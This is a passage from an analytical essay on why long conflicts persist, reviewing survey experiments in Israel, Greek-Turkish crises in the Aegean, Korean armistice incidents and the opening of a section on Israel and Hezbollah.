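The dataset lists Azerbaijan's conflict with Nagorno-Karabakh separately from its conflict with Armenia. The first ended with the elimination of one party, Nagorno-Karabakh, whose institutions formally dissolved at the start of 2024. The second moved toward negotiation, and in March 2025 Armenia and Azerbaijan agreed on the text of a peace treaty, which their foreign ministers initialed in Washington that August. The two governments also agreed on a transit route across southern Armenia to Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan cut off from the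 rest. But Azerbaijan refused to sign the treaty until Armenia changed its constitution, which Azerbaijan regarded as containing a claim to Nagorno-Karabakh.

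## Surveys and experiments in societies at long conflict

Armenia's leaders had little support at home for concessions to Azerbaijan, and many scholars think long conflicts produce this kind of resistance. Over the years, people come to see the enemy as impossible to live with, and some politicians, officers and smugglers grow dependent on the hostility. Both changes make a settlement harder to reach, so a conflict could continue even after its original cause has lost importance.

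The claim that hatred prolongs wars is hard to test, because long wars might instead produce hatred. Researchers try to separate the two effects with experiments. They give randomly chosen people a message or a proposed deal and compare their answers with those of people who received a different one.

### Beliefs that help a society endure

The Israeli psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal (1998), in *Societal Beliefs in Times of Intractable Conflict*, proposed that certain shared beliefs help a society cope with a long conflict. These beliefs concern the justice of the society's goals, its security, the illegitimacy of the opponent, the society's virtues, patriotism, unity and peace. Peace belongs on the list because people who are sure that they want it tend to blame the other side for its absence.

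Such beliefs give meaning to losses, justify harming the enemy and persuade people to serve. According to *The Informative Process Model as a New Intervention for Attitude Change*, societies in conflict therefore put great effort into teaching them, and over time the beliefs become widespread and hard to change.

Rouhana and Bar-Tal (1998), in *Psychological Dynamics of Intractable Ethnonational Conflicts*, argue that the beliefs that help people cope with a conflict also perpetuate it. For example, the belief that the enemy understands only force gives soldiers a reason to fight and their government a reason to dismiss a peace offer as a trick. When the offer fails and the fighting continues, the belief seems to be confirmed.

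Bar-Tal found these beliefs in Israeli school textbooks. The textbooks are evidence of what the state taught, but not of whether pupils believed it or whether their beliefs affected later government actions.

### Offering money for sacred land

In Fearon's account of bargaining, two sides that cannot easily divide something can pay each other instead. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how people react to such payments. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

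All the participants opposed the compromises, but some also refused to trade the land or right at stake for peace, however much their people would benefit. These "moral absolutists" made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about 80 percent of the refugees.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version created a Palestinian state and required Israel to give up 99 percent of the West Bank. The second version added a payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States. The third had no payment, but the Palestinians gave up their claim that refugees have a right to return to Israel, a claim many of them hold sacred. The basic deal already excluded any return of refugees, so this concession was meant to be symbolic.

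The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it increased absolutists' anger and their support for violent resistance to the deal. In some experiments the added benefit was a life free of violence instead of money, so disgust at a bribe does not fully explain the reaction.

Symbolic concessions by the other side reduced the absolutists' opposition. Among the students, the concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by nearly half, which would lower a rate of 20 percent, for example, to about 11 percent. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters.

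Participants who were not absolutists became less hostile after reading the same offers, which makes it less likely that absolutists were reacting to the payment as a sign of a bad deal, or doubting that anyone would keep paying for a century. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers could randomly assign only the deals, not the participants' beliefs. The experiments also measured how strongly people rejected deals that they all opposed, so a drop in hostility does not show that people would vote for a deal.

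At least one official described his position in similar terms. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led Palestinian government, told an interviewer that Israel should first apologize for "our tragedy in 1948," after which the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

*What Sustains Wars* concludes more broadly that business-like negotiation would probably fail in intractable conflicts. The 2007 results do not support such a broad conclusion, since many participants responded to incentives. Some governments have also responded to them. Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt under their 1979 treaty, and both countries received large amounts of American aid. Most Israelis valued the Sinai for security and did not regard it as sacred.

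### Exaggerating a belief until it seems absurd

If shared beliefs prolong a conflict, weakening them should make people more willing to compromise. Directly contradicting people's beliefs often provokes resistance. In *Paradoxical thinking as a new avenue of intervention to promote peace*, Hameiri, Porat and colleagues (2014) instead tried messages that agreed with familiar Israeli beliefs but took them to an extreme, hoping people would reconsider them.

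Business Insider's *Scientists say there's a surprising way to change people's political views* describes an experiment in which researchers recruited 161 Jewish Israelis, about 60 percent of them on the political right, a few months before Israel's 2013 election. One group repeatedly watched short videos that presented the conflict as a positive experience underlying Jewish identity, while the other watched videos about tourism in Israel.

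Participants who saw the conflict videos later expressed more conciliatory attitudes, especially if they were politically centrist or right-wing. They were also more likely to report voting for parties that favored a peaceful resolution, and their attitudes remained more conciliatory a year later.

These are striking results for a few short videos, but the sample was small. If the two groups were equal in size, each had about 48 right-wing participants. With groups that small, a difference in voting would have to be close to 20 percentage points to stand out from chance. The votes were also self-reported, and people who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want.

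A field experiment in 2015 addressed the last problem by hiding the connection between the messages and the survey. *Moderating attitudes in times of violence through paradoxical thinking intervention* reports that hawkish residents of the targeted city became less attached to beliefs supporting the conflict, and that they supported aggressive policies less than similar people elsewhere did. Bownds (2016) describes the experiment in *Paradoxical thinking intervention can moderate attitudes in violent times*. For six weeks, the researchers spread their messages through videos, billboards, balloons and brochures in a largely right-wing and religious city of about 25,000 people. One video ended, "For the heroes, we probably need the conflict." The researchers surveyed 215 residents and 320 people from other places, during a wave of knife attacks across Israel.

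The campaign reached people in ordinary life and during violence, which makes its results more relevant to politics. But everyone who received the messages lived in one city. If a local event also softened opinion there, the survey could not separate its effect from the campaign's.

Levy, Kluge and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results in *The paradoxical brain*, a later replication of an earlier version of the method that used interviews instead of videos. They preregistered their predictions, recruited 80 Jewish Israelis with hawkish views, and analysed data from 79 of them. An interviewer asked one group exaggerated questions, such as why it was "an absolute fact" that Israel's army was the most moral in the world. The other group heard questions that contradicted their views, such as why the army often acted immorally.

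The exaggerated questions did not significantly change what participants said about the conflict, including their support for peace policies. After the exaggerated interview, however, participants' brains responded more similarly to one another while they listened to political statements. Levy and colleagues interpret this as a possible change of perspective, but acknowledge that it could also mean participants had become more vigilant. Greater vigilance seems at least as likely, because the similarity increased both for statements participants agreed with and for those they rejected, and it was unrelated to their answers.

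With so few participants, the replication could have missed a small effect on attitudes, but three of its authors had worked on the 2014 experiment, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the result. The proposed mechanism has also changed. Business Insider reported that the original researchers suspected the messages worked because they did not threaten people, whereas Levy and colleagues say the method works by threatening people's identity. They also cite a review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice and hostility between groups, which found that small samples and selective publication had exaggerated most of the effects.

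### A test during the Gaza war

Ushomirsky, Aldar and colleagues (2026), in *Changing Minds in Times of War*, tested seven messages, styled as social media posts, on 1,237 Jewish Israelis during the January 2025 ceasefire in Gaza. A message about what Israel stood to lose by continuing the war increased support for ending it across the sample. Another message, which grouped Israelis by their attitudes to the war instead of their political identity, did so mainly among left-wing participants.

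Testing seven messages on one sample makes it easier to compare them, but also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. If none of them had any effect and each had a 5 percent chance of appearing to work, there would be about a 30 percent chance that at least one would appear to work. Testing the successful message again on a new sample would be more convincing than the tournament alone.

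That message fits Zartman's argument that parties negotiate once they find a stalemate painful, because it drew attention to costs and did not ask Israelis to think better of Palestinians. But different people may care about different costs. An earlier study, *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts*, found that a warning about the conflict's threat to Israel's democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious Israelis. It found only partial support for the general idea that information about losses promotes compromise.

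### Leaders who concede and get nothing back

Even if most citizens would accept a compromise, a leader may fear losing office over it. Colaresi (2004), in *When Doves Cry*, argued that a leader who cooperates with a rival and gets nothing in return is more likely to lose power than one who takes a harder line. A competitor at home can point to the unreturned concession as proof of weakness and promise to be tougher. Colaresi found strong evidence of this higher risk in data from 1950 to 1990.

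An example with invented numbers shows how this could prolong a rivalry. A leader has a 60 percent chance of staying in office. A concession would raise this to 70 percent if the rival reciprocated and lower it to 40 percent if not, so a leader who wants to stay in office should concede only if the chance of reciprocation is at least two-thirds. The country would gain 20 units from a reciprocated concession and lose 10 from an unreciprocated one, so it would benefit on average whenever the chance is above one-third. If the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, the leader will therefore not make a concession that the country would, on average, benefit from.

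Leaders do not choose at random when to make concessions, which complicates Colaresi's finding. A leader already in trouble at home may make concessions to ease the burden of a rivalry, then lose office because of that trouble rather than the concessions. But *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may wait to pursue diplomacy until they are comfortably ahead in the polls. If so, the leaders who took the risk were those best able to survive it, and the data could understate the danger to the rest.

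Hawks have an advantage here because voters know less about the rival than their leaders do. Suppose voters think there is a 30 percent chance that peace is possible. A dove always proposes a deal when peace is possible, and does so half the time when it isn't. A hawk proposes one half the time when peace is possible, and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. Voters should then put the chance that peace is possible at 46 percent after a dove's proposal and 81 percent after a hawk's.

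If voters insist on being more than half sure, the dove in this example can never get a deal approved, while the hawk can but passes up half the opportunities. A dovish dictator, who doesn't need their approval, can pursue all of them. Goldfien therefore expects hawks to be better placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies. He tests this on the end of the Cold War, under Reagan and Gorbachev, and on peace between Israel and Egypt, under Begin and Sadat. In both cases, the elected hawk could win support at home and the unelected dove was free to make bold offers.

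The two rivalries differed in geography, the balance of power and whether they involved a territorial dispute, so none of these can easily explain why both ended. But Goldfien selected two successes, so his cases can't show how often similar pairs of leaders fail to end a rivalry. Labels such as "hawk" are also relative. Goldfien calls Syria's Hafiz al-Asad a hawk, while Cox describes him as more moderate than the rival he defeated.

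Leaders without voters to fear can still face punishment. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, and hard-liners attempted a coup against Gorbachev in 1991. The attackers had several grievances, so peace with a rival does not fully explain what they did, but the attacks are a reason to doubt that unelected doves are as free to make peace as the argument requires.

### From opinion to policy

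Governments can ignore public opinion for a long time. In the summer of 2025, a poll by the Israel Democracy Institute suggested that about two-thirds of the public supported a deal with Hamas to end the war. Yet in late July the government was discussing expanding its operations in Gaza. Bachega (2025) notes in *Are Israeli views shifting on the war in Gaza?* that Prime Minister Netanyahu depended on ultranationalist ministers who wanted Jews to settle in Gaza. A message that persuaded another 5 percent of the public would not have changed his dependence on them.

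Small shifts in a leader's popularity can matter more in a close election. Ginges and colleagues argue that a change of a few percentage points can have large consequences, and they cite the 2006 Palestinian election as an example. Hamas won 44 percent of the vote, against 41 percent for its rival Fatah, and received 57 percent of the seats.

Leaders and events also change opinion. In November 1977 Sadat unexpectedly flew to Jerusalem and called for peace in return for land. Israeli voters polled just after the visit, on both the left and the right, were more willing to give up territory than those polled the month before. After Hamas's attack in October 2023, Israelis in the center and on the left moved to the right, and Jewish Israelis largely came to oppose peace negotiations. Shifts like these could easily undo a campaign's effect, even one that would otherwise last a year.

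Nearly all of these experiments also concern the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and most sampled only one side of it. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* is about Northern Ireland's peace process, but its participants were Jewish Israelis. One study in *Appeals to shared suffering in the context of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* recruited American Jews and Muslims. *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* is a rare study of a different conflict. Israel holds competitive elections and frequent polls, and its citizens suffer less of the violence than Palestinians do, so its public may react differently from one that lives under bombardment or a dictatorship.

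### Distrust that may be justified

A rationalist would say that much of what Bar-Tal describes comes from experience. If the other side has broken earlier agreements, or would gain by breaking the next one, it is reasonable to expect betrayal. Fearon's commitment problem can arise without hatred, and citizens who understood it would also oppose such an agreement.

Israeli polls give this reply some support. In monthly surveys of Jewish Israelis from 2001 to 2020, expectations that negotiations would bring peace tended to change before support for negotiating did, rather than after. Support also fell after Hamas's unexpected election victory in 2006, although there had been no new attack to provoke anger. Some apparent hostility to compromise may therefore be doubt that it would work.

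The sacred-value experiments are harder to explain this way. Symbolic concessions reduced absolutists' anger but did not make them noticeably more confident that either side would carry out the deal. Expectations and moral commitments both seem to matter, so a deal that satisfied one could still fail because of the other.

Learning accurately from the past can also keep two rivals in conflict. For example, a state that would gain 30 from an agreement its rival honors and lose 20 from one the rival breaks should sign only if it thinks the chance that the rival will comply is above 40 percent. The rival has honored one of five past agreements, so the state estimates 20 percent and refuses. If a new government then makes the rival 60 percent reliable, another agreement would be worth 10 on average. But the state keeps refusing, so it never discovers that its once reasonable estimate is out of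 date. A smaller agreement would test the rival at less risk, though the rival might honor it only to gain trust for a larger betrayal.

### What each mechanism requires

Anger at being offered money for holy land depends on human psychology, or something that works much like it. An actor that only weighed gains and losses would always prefer the deal with the extra billion dollars. Much of Bar-Tal's account also depends on human needs, such as finding meaning in a death or thinking well of one's own group.

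Conciliatory leaders can be punished only if at least one side has internal competition for power, so that someone can replace the leader and benefit from the leader's failure. The voters need not hate anyone, and in the example above they reason correctly from what they know. A sole decision-maker whom nobody could remove would not face this problem, however hostile the rival.

Any actor that learns about a rival only from the agreements it tries, whether a person, a government or a computer program, could be too distrustful to try one and so never find out whether its distrust is justified. Inspections or a trusted third party could solve this problem by providing evidence about the rival without a risky agreement.

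In an actual conflict, people can refuse to compromise because they expect betrayal or because they would not trade the land for anything. Researchers could partly separate these reasons by adding a credible outside guarantee to the hypothetical deals, which should make only the people who expect betrayal more willing to accept.

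## Greece and Turkey, and the two Koreas: hostility held within limits

Surveys help explain why people oppose a settlement, but not why governments that refuse to settle also stop short of all-out war. To explain that restraint, historians can study the reasons leaders gave during crises and the limits they kept to. But Greece and Turkey, like North and South Korea, stand out because they have avoided full-scale war for decades, and other rivals may have had similar allies and hotlines and fought anyway.

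### The Aegean and Cyprus

Greece and Turkey have both belonged to NATO since 1952. The Treaty of Lausanne set the borders of modern Turkey in 1923, and half a century of relative quiet followed. According to Crisis Group's *Turkey-Greece* (2021), that quiet ended when new drilling technology and wider maritime zones started a rush for seabed resources.

The Aegean has more than 2,400 islands, most of them Greek, and some lie very close to the Turkish coast. The two governments disagree about several things:

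- Territorial waters: Greece applies a limit of 6 nautical miles and says it may extend this to 12. Turkey says it would treat an extension as an act of war, because Greek waters would then impede its access to the high seas.
- Seabed: Greece says that its islands have their own continental shelf, while Turkey regards the shelf as an extension of its mainland.
- Airspace: Greece claims a 10-mile limit, which Turkey rejects.
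- Islands: Turkey wants Greece to demilitarize several eastern islands and questions who owns hundreds of uninhabited islets. Greece refuses to discuss either issue.

These rules make small islands valuable. In open water, a 6-nautical-mile limit around a single rock encloses about 390 square kilometers of sea, and a 12-mile limit encloses about 1,550. The governments also disagree about how to settle their disputes. Greece wants the International Court of Justice to draw the seabed boundary, while Turkey wants to negotiate first and to cover all the disputes together.

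Cyprus made the quarrel much worse. In July 1974 the military junta ruling Greece backed a coup meant to unite the island with Greece, and Turkey invaded. Greece ordered a general mobilization, but it went badly and the junta fell within days. Cyprus is also much closer to Turkey than to the Greek mainland, so Greece had little chance of reversing the invasion. Greek weakness probably did more than mediation to keep the war from spreading to the Aegean. Turkish troops have remained in the northern third of Cyprus, and only Turkey recognizes the state that Turkish Cypriots later declared there. After the invasion, Greece sent troops to its eastern islands and Turkey created a new army on the opposite coast, and each still complains about the other's deployment.

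### The crises of 1976, 1987 and 1996

In August 1976 Turkey sent a research ship escorted by a warship into waters that Greece claimed, and Greece put its armed forces on full alert. The United States got both sides to back down by offering Greece military aid and offering to end the arms embargo it had imposed on Turkey after the invasion of Cyprus. In November Greece and Turkey agreed in Bern to negotiate in secret and to avoid actions that could disrupt the talks.

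The crisis of March 1987 grew out of a misunderstanding about an international consortium that planned to drill for oil in disputed waters near the island of Thasos. According to Loizides, in *Greece on Aegean oil crisis with Turkey*, the Greek government wanted to take control of the consortium to stop it from drilling. Turkish officials concluded that Greece intended to drill, so they responded by licensing their own state oil company to explore. The Greeks saw this as aggression.

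Turkey ordered a survey ship to sail under naval escort, and the Greek prime minister, Andreas Papandreou, promised to stop it by force. Greeks began to hoard canned food, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Greece, Turkey Ease Tensions in Aegean Dispute*. Papandreou also ordered an American base closed, a move that in Loizides's view forced the United States and NATO to intervene on Greece's side. They pressed Turkey to back down. The Turkish prime minister, Turgut Özal, called off the survey after Greece assured him that it would not drill in disputed areas either.

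An ally that mediates can encourage the behavior it later has to stop. A government that expects Washington to step in can threaten force more freely, because it is less likely to have to carry out the threat.

In 1988 Greece and Turkey signed agreements to avoid harassing each other's forces in international waters and airspace, to avoid long exercises that block parts of the sea, and to suspend exercises in summer. According to *Failed Dialogue* (Khachatryan and Hambaryan, 2025), the optimism after Papandreou and Özal met in Davos that year soon faded because the disputes over Cyprus, minority rights and the military balance persisted.

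The next crisis began on December 25, 1995, when a Turkish cargo ship ran aground on an uninhabited islet of about ten acres, which Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak. According to the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *Greece and Turkey* (1996), the captain at first refused Greek help, saying the islet was Turkish. A Greek mayor raised the Greek flag there. On January 28 Turkish journalists replaced it with a Turkish one, and Greek commandos restored the Greek flag later that day. Up to 20 vessels gathered nearby. Early on January 31, Turkish commandos landed on the rock next to the islet.

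American officials saw signs that Turkey was planning to take the islet and that Greece was planning to reinforce it. Richard Holbrooke, an assistant secretary of state, persuaded both sides by telephone to accept a formula, which To Vima's *29 years ago today* gives as "No ships, no troops, no flags." Both withdrew within hours.

Greece and Turkey each promised the United States that they would withdraw, because neither would make the promise to the other. This got around the commitment problem, since a government that broke its word would have deceived an ally it needed. The arrangement also restored the pre-crisis situation, so neither side had to give up its claim.

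The islet's small value made withdrawal easier, but it also meant that a few journalists with a flag could start the crisis. Both governments were politically weak. The Greek government had been in office for barely a week, and Turkey had only a caretaker government. Even with American mediation, the Greek opposition leader called the withdrawal an act of treason.

### Thaws, and the standoff of 2020

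Relations between Greece and Turkey worsened in 1999, when Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, after he had taken refuge in the Greek embassy in Kenya. Yet the two foreign ministers began a rapprochement later that year. When earthquakes struck both countries in August and September, each sent help to the other. The earthquakes made friendship more popular, but they only partly explain the thaw, because the ministers had already started talking and the United States had been pressing for better relations for years.

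The thaw made accidents less dangerous. In May 2006 a Greek and a Turkish fighter jet collided south of Rhodes, and the Greek pilot died. The chiefs of staff contacted each other and calmed the situation. Ten years earlier, a dispute over flags had brought the two countries much closer to war.

From 2002 to 2016 Greek and Turkish diplomats held about 60 rounds of exploratory talks. After two years they seemed closer than ever to a deal on the seabed, territorial waters and airspace, but they never reached one. The talks broke down after eight Turkish officers sought refuge in Greece following the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016.

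In July 2020 Turkey announced it would search for gas south of Kastellorizo, a small Greek island near the Turkish coast. Both countries deployed their fleets, and on August 12 a Greek frigate hit a Turkish one. A Greek defense source called it an accident and Ankara called it a provocation, according to The Algemeiner's *Greek, Turkish Warships in 'Mini Collision' Ankara Calls Provocative* (2020). Nobody died, and both ships continued to operate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged that the collision could have had serious repercussions if it had killed anyone.

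The standoff lasted for weeks more and ended only under pressure from European leaders. Turkey withdrew its survey ship in mid-September, which helped it avoid European Union sanctions, but the ship returned to disputed waters in October and stayed until late November. Turkey also kept the ship within an unwritten limit, the 28th meridian, which it had once treated as its de facto sea border with Greece. It did so even though a 2019 agreement with Libya claimed waters beyond that line. The ships were far from any known gas deposit, so neither side was about to lose a working gas field.

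On October 1, NATO (2020) announced a hotline between the Greek and Turkish militaries. This was too late to have limited that summer's confrontation, and Crisis Group found no sign that anyone had used the hotline by May 2021. NATO did help later that October, after Greece scheduled an exercise on Turkey's national holiday and Turkey responded by planning one on Greece's. Both countries canceled their exercises after NATO intervened.

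In 2023 Greece and Turkey signed the Athens Declaration on friendly relations. On November 28, 2026, President Erdogan met Greece's president in Istanbul and spoke of turning the Aegean into a sea of peace, but the disputes over territorial waters, the continental shelf, energy and airspace remained, according to Xinhua's *Turkish president calls for Aegean stability in talks with Greek counterpart* (2026). Two months earlier, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, had visited Kastellorizo, and a Turkish newspaper accused him of playing with fire (Κουτσομύτης, *Θερμό φθινόπωρο στα ελληνοτουρκικά*, 2026).

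The core dispute has therefore remained unresolved through every period of better relations. One reason may be that governments see no urgent need to compromise during those periods, and compromise is always unpopular when relations are bad. An expert told Crisis Group that even discussing demilitarization of the eastern islands would be "political suicide for any Greek government."

### The Korean armistice

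Each Korean state came close to eliminating the other. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and soon held most of it. American-led forces then drove north almost to the Chinese border before China intervened. The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting near the line where it had begun. Each side pulled its forces back two kilometers, which created a demilitarized zone across the peninsula. No peace treaty followed, so the two states are technically still at war.

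The armistice did not settle the boundary at sea. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, later drew the Northern Limit Line in the Yellow Sea, but North Korea rejects it. South Korea's Yeonpyeong Island lies just south of the line.

Neither side can now expect an acceptable victory. North Korea has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul, so it could kill very large numbers of people, but its government would probably not survive the war that followed. South Korea and the United States could probably defeat the North's army, but the South would suffer enormous casualties and destruction, and China might intervene again.

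Some South Korean strategists hope to avoid this harm by killing the North's leaders before they can order a nuclear strike. 38 North's *Frienemies* (2013), an essay on a website about North Korea, calls this a fantasy. In 2003 the United States tried to kill Saddam Hussein at the start of its invasion of Iraq, but he was not at the site it struck, and Iraq then launched 23 missiles in three weeks. A plan to attack the leadership may also give North Korea a reason to fire early, which is the first-strike problem in Powell's model.

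### Raids and attacks, 1968 to 2010

In January 1968, 31 North Korean guerrillas crossed the demilitarized zone to assassinate South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee. They failed, but a day later the North seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. In November about 120 commandos landed on the South's east coast and caused considerable military and civilian casualties.

The United States was fighting in Vietnam, and North Korea was holding the ship's crew, so Washington negotiated for the crew's release instead of retaliating. The talks took most of the year. Park wanted to strike back, but President Johnson sent an envoy to dissuade him and offered more military aid. Washington used a similar offer in the Aegean eight years later.

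North Korea continued its attacks. In 1983 it killed several South Korean ministers with a bomb in Rangoon, and in 1987 it destroyed an airliner. Attacks like these then stopped for about two decades.

On March 26, 2010, an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 of its crew. An international investigation concluded that North Korea had torpedoed it, which the North denied. On November 23, North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong and killed two marines and two civilians (Kim 2011, *Combating NK Nuclear Blackmail*).

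South Korea fired back about 80 shells at targets near the border and sent fighter jets to the area, but the jets did not attack. According to *Did Deterrence Against North Korea Fail in 2010?* (Jimbo, 2011), the United States took no direct part in the initial reply, and North Korea did not escalate further. China had blocked action by the UN Security Council after the sinking, but by December the Carnegie Endowment (2010) saw signs that the shelling and the disclosure of a new uranium plant had changed China's view of the risks.

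### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that nuclear weapons can make small conflicts more likely. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safe starting a minor clash, because it expects the other to stop before the clash becomes a major war. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. It strictly concerns two nuclear powers, and South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend the South with its own.

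An example with invented numbers shows how nuclear weapons could either encourage or discourage raids. Suppose the attacker gains 5 from a raid, but would lose 2 if the victim made a small reply and 100 if it started a full-scale war. The raid is worthwhile only if the chance of a full-scale war is below about 3 percent. If nuclear weapons make the victim more cautious and cut that chance from 5 percent to 2 percent, the raid becomes worthwhile. But they also make a full-scale war more destructive. If the attacker would now lose 1,000 in such a war, the raid is worthwhile only if the chance is below 0.3 percent. Nuclear weapons encourage raids only if they reduce the chance of a full-scale war by a larger factor than they increase the attacker's losses from one.

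As 38 North points out, Snyder thought that states were nearly as likely to avoid conventional attacks for fear of escalation as to feel emboldened. The essay compares nuclear weapons to seat belts. Some economists think that drivers who feel safer drive more recklessly, and a government with nuclear weapons may likewise use its added security to take other risks. It doesn't have to, which would explain why nuclear states behave differently from one another.

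The timing of the 2010 attacks supports the paradox. North Korea carried out its second, more successful nuclear test in 2009. Shortly before shelling Yeonpyeong, it showed its new uranium plant to a visiting American scientist, which Jimbo interprets as a warning against large-scale retaliation. The North also tested South Korea's tolerance in small steps. Joshua Pollack notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Korea* (2010) that North Korean shells landed north of the disputed sea line in January and south of it in August. South Korea protested both times but did not fire back.

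Jimbo tentatively concludes that deterrence failed in 2010 but control of escalation succeeded. That fits the paradox, but it doesn't show that nuclear weapons caused the attacks. North Korea was at least as violent from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it had none. A common reply is that its artillery already threatened Seoul much as a nuclear bomb would, but the artillery was still there in the 1990s, when the worst attacks had stopped.

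Pollack suggests that a nuclear-armed superpower protected the North during the Cold War, that the North then lost this protection, and that it later had little reason to attack while the South pursued its "Sunshine" policy of engagement. Relations worsened around 2008, and by 2009 the North had its own bomb. This account fits every period, but it relies on several causes, and a single country's history is too short to separate them. Other causes are also possible, since Kim Jong Il was ill and preparing to hand over power, and South Korean ships had badly damaged a North Korean patrol boat in November 2009.

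The years after 2010 also don't fit a simple version of the paradox well. The Nautilus Institute's *North Korean Nuclear Nationalism and the Threat of Nuclear War in Korea* suggested that the shelling might be part of a series of such provocations. North Korea's arsenal grew a great deal over the following decade, but the incidents were mostly smaller. South Korea's promise to respond more forcefully to the next attack may have offset any confidence the North gained from its weapons.

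### The 2018 agreement and its collapse

In September 2018 Kim Jong Un and South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, signed a declaration in Pyongyang, and their defense ministers signed a military agreement to reduce the risk of clashes. The military agreement banned artillery drills and large field exercises near the land border. It also set up no-fly zones above the border and buffer zones at sea. The two sides also removed some of their guard posts from the demilitarized zone.

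The agreement broke down after North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, which the agreement did not cover. South Korea responded by suspending the no-fly zone, and the North abandoned the whole agreement a day later. South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024, after the North sent balloons full of garbage across the border. The rules may have made accidents less likely, but neither government had enough reason to keep them once the wider relationship deteriorated.

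Kim also gave up unification as a goal, and he now calls South Korea the "most hostile state" (Χατζημιχάλης, 2026, *Νότια Κορέα*). Dropping that goal could make coexistence easier, because two governments that both claim the whole peninsula cannot both get what they want. So far it has not, and in June 2026 North Korea was pledging a further arms buildup (Park, 2026, *Why North Korea prefers a 'hostile' neighbour to Seoul's peace efforts*).

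South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wants peaceful coexistence and a permanent settlement to replace the armistice. On September 21, 2026, an explosion in the demilitarized zone injured three South Korean service members. *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (Yi, 2026) reports that Seoul blamed North Korean mines and the UN Command called the explosion an armistice violation. Lee responded by promising to keep looking for ways to reduce tensions. His government was also working privately to arrange talks between North Korea and the United States.

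### Lines, allies, channels and replies

In both rivalries the land border is clear, and many of the dangerous incidents have occurred at sea, where the two sides disagree about the boundary. A clear line helps because both governments know when someone has crossed it and where to withdraw afterwards, but it does not prevent every crossing or clash. North Korean guerrillas crossed one of the most heavily guarded borders in the world in 1968, and a clash on the Greek-Turkish land border killed three guards in December 1986.

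Allies had more influence on how crises ended. Greece and Turkey share an ally, the United States, which could offer something to both and pass promises between them. In Korea each side has its own patron, so restraint depends on Washington and Beijing each holding back its partner. Research on rival states found that a common ally makes a rivalry more likely to end, but Greece and Turkey have had one for more than seventy years without settling theirs. A shared ally can also lose interest. Crisis Group found that the United States had become less involved in the Aegean by 2020, and that European leaders had less leverage.

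Direct channels worked when both sides already wanted to use them, as after the jet collision in 2006. They are less useful when one side prefers silence, as when North Korea stopped answering the South's routine calls in April 2023. In the crises of 1996 and 2010, the most important telephone calls seem to have been between the United States and its own allies.

South Korea limited where and how it responded in 2010, so North Korea could see that the response was not the start of an invasion. Israel and Hezbollah relied on similar unwritten limits for years. But a limited response may also invite another attack. Jimbo thinks that the weak international response to the sinking of the *Cheonan* probably encouraged the North to shell Yeonpyeong eight months later.

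### How much was luck

Restraint in 2010 was less certain than it appeared. Jimbo wrote in 2011 that both Koreas and the United States seemed keen to control escalation. But in his 2014 memoir, Robert Gates, the U.S. secretary of defense in 2010, described how South Korea had first planned to retaliate with aircraft and artillery. Business Insider's *Robert Gates' Book* reports that he considered the plans "disproportionately aggressive" and feared that the exchanges could escalate dangerously. He, President Obama and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton spent days on the telephone with their South Korean counterparts.

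Lee Myung-bak, South Korea's president in 2010, said instead that he had ordered a strike and that his own military officials had held him back because they feared the American reaction. Each man's version makes him look good, Gates as a calming influence and Lee as a leader willing to fight. But the two men agree that South Korea seriously considered a larger attack.

In 1996 the Greek government was poorly prepared to control a crisis. Proto Thema's *Imia thirty years later* (2026) describes how nobody invited the head of the intelligence service to a decisive meeting. When the military chief asked for rules of engagement, the prime minister reportedly asked what those were. A Greek navy helicopter crashed during the crisis, killing its crew of three. If the government had believed Turkey shot it down, withdrawing would have been much harder. Greece's defense minister said afterwards that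 "any incident could have led to all-out war."

He may have exaggerated, since several deadly incidents did not lead to war. The helicopter crash did not stop the withdrawal, and the sinking of the *Cheonan* killed 46 people without provoking a military response. Leaders in both rivalries apparently had strong reasons to avoid war and looked for ways out when it seemed close.

Greece and Turkey avoided war in the crises of 1976, 1987, 1996 and 2020, but four crises are too few to show how safe these reasons made the two countries. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of leading to war, they would avoid war in all four about 66 percent of the time. If the chance were 25 percent, they would still do so about 32 percent of the time.

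## Israel and Hezbollah: limits that held for years and then failed

The limits in the Aegean and Korea have held so far. Israel and Hezbollah, an armed movement in Lebanon, also limited their hostility for 17 years after their 2006 war, but those limits failed in 2024. Two wars followed, and in late November 2026 Israel was still bombing Lebanon during a ceasefire.

### A state against a movement

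Israel has a modern air force and, by most accounts, nuclear weapons. Hezbollah has neither and has no prospect of conquering Israel. But before 2023, outside analysts estimated that it had 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles, enough to hit Israeli cities and power stations for weeks. Israel could expect to win a war, but also to suffer serious damage.

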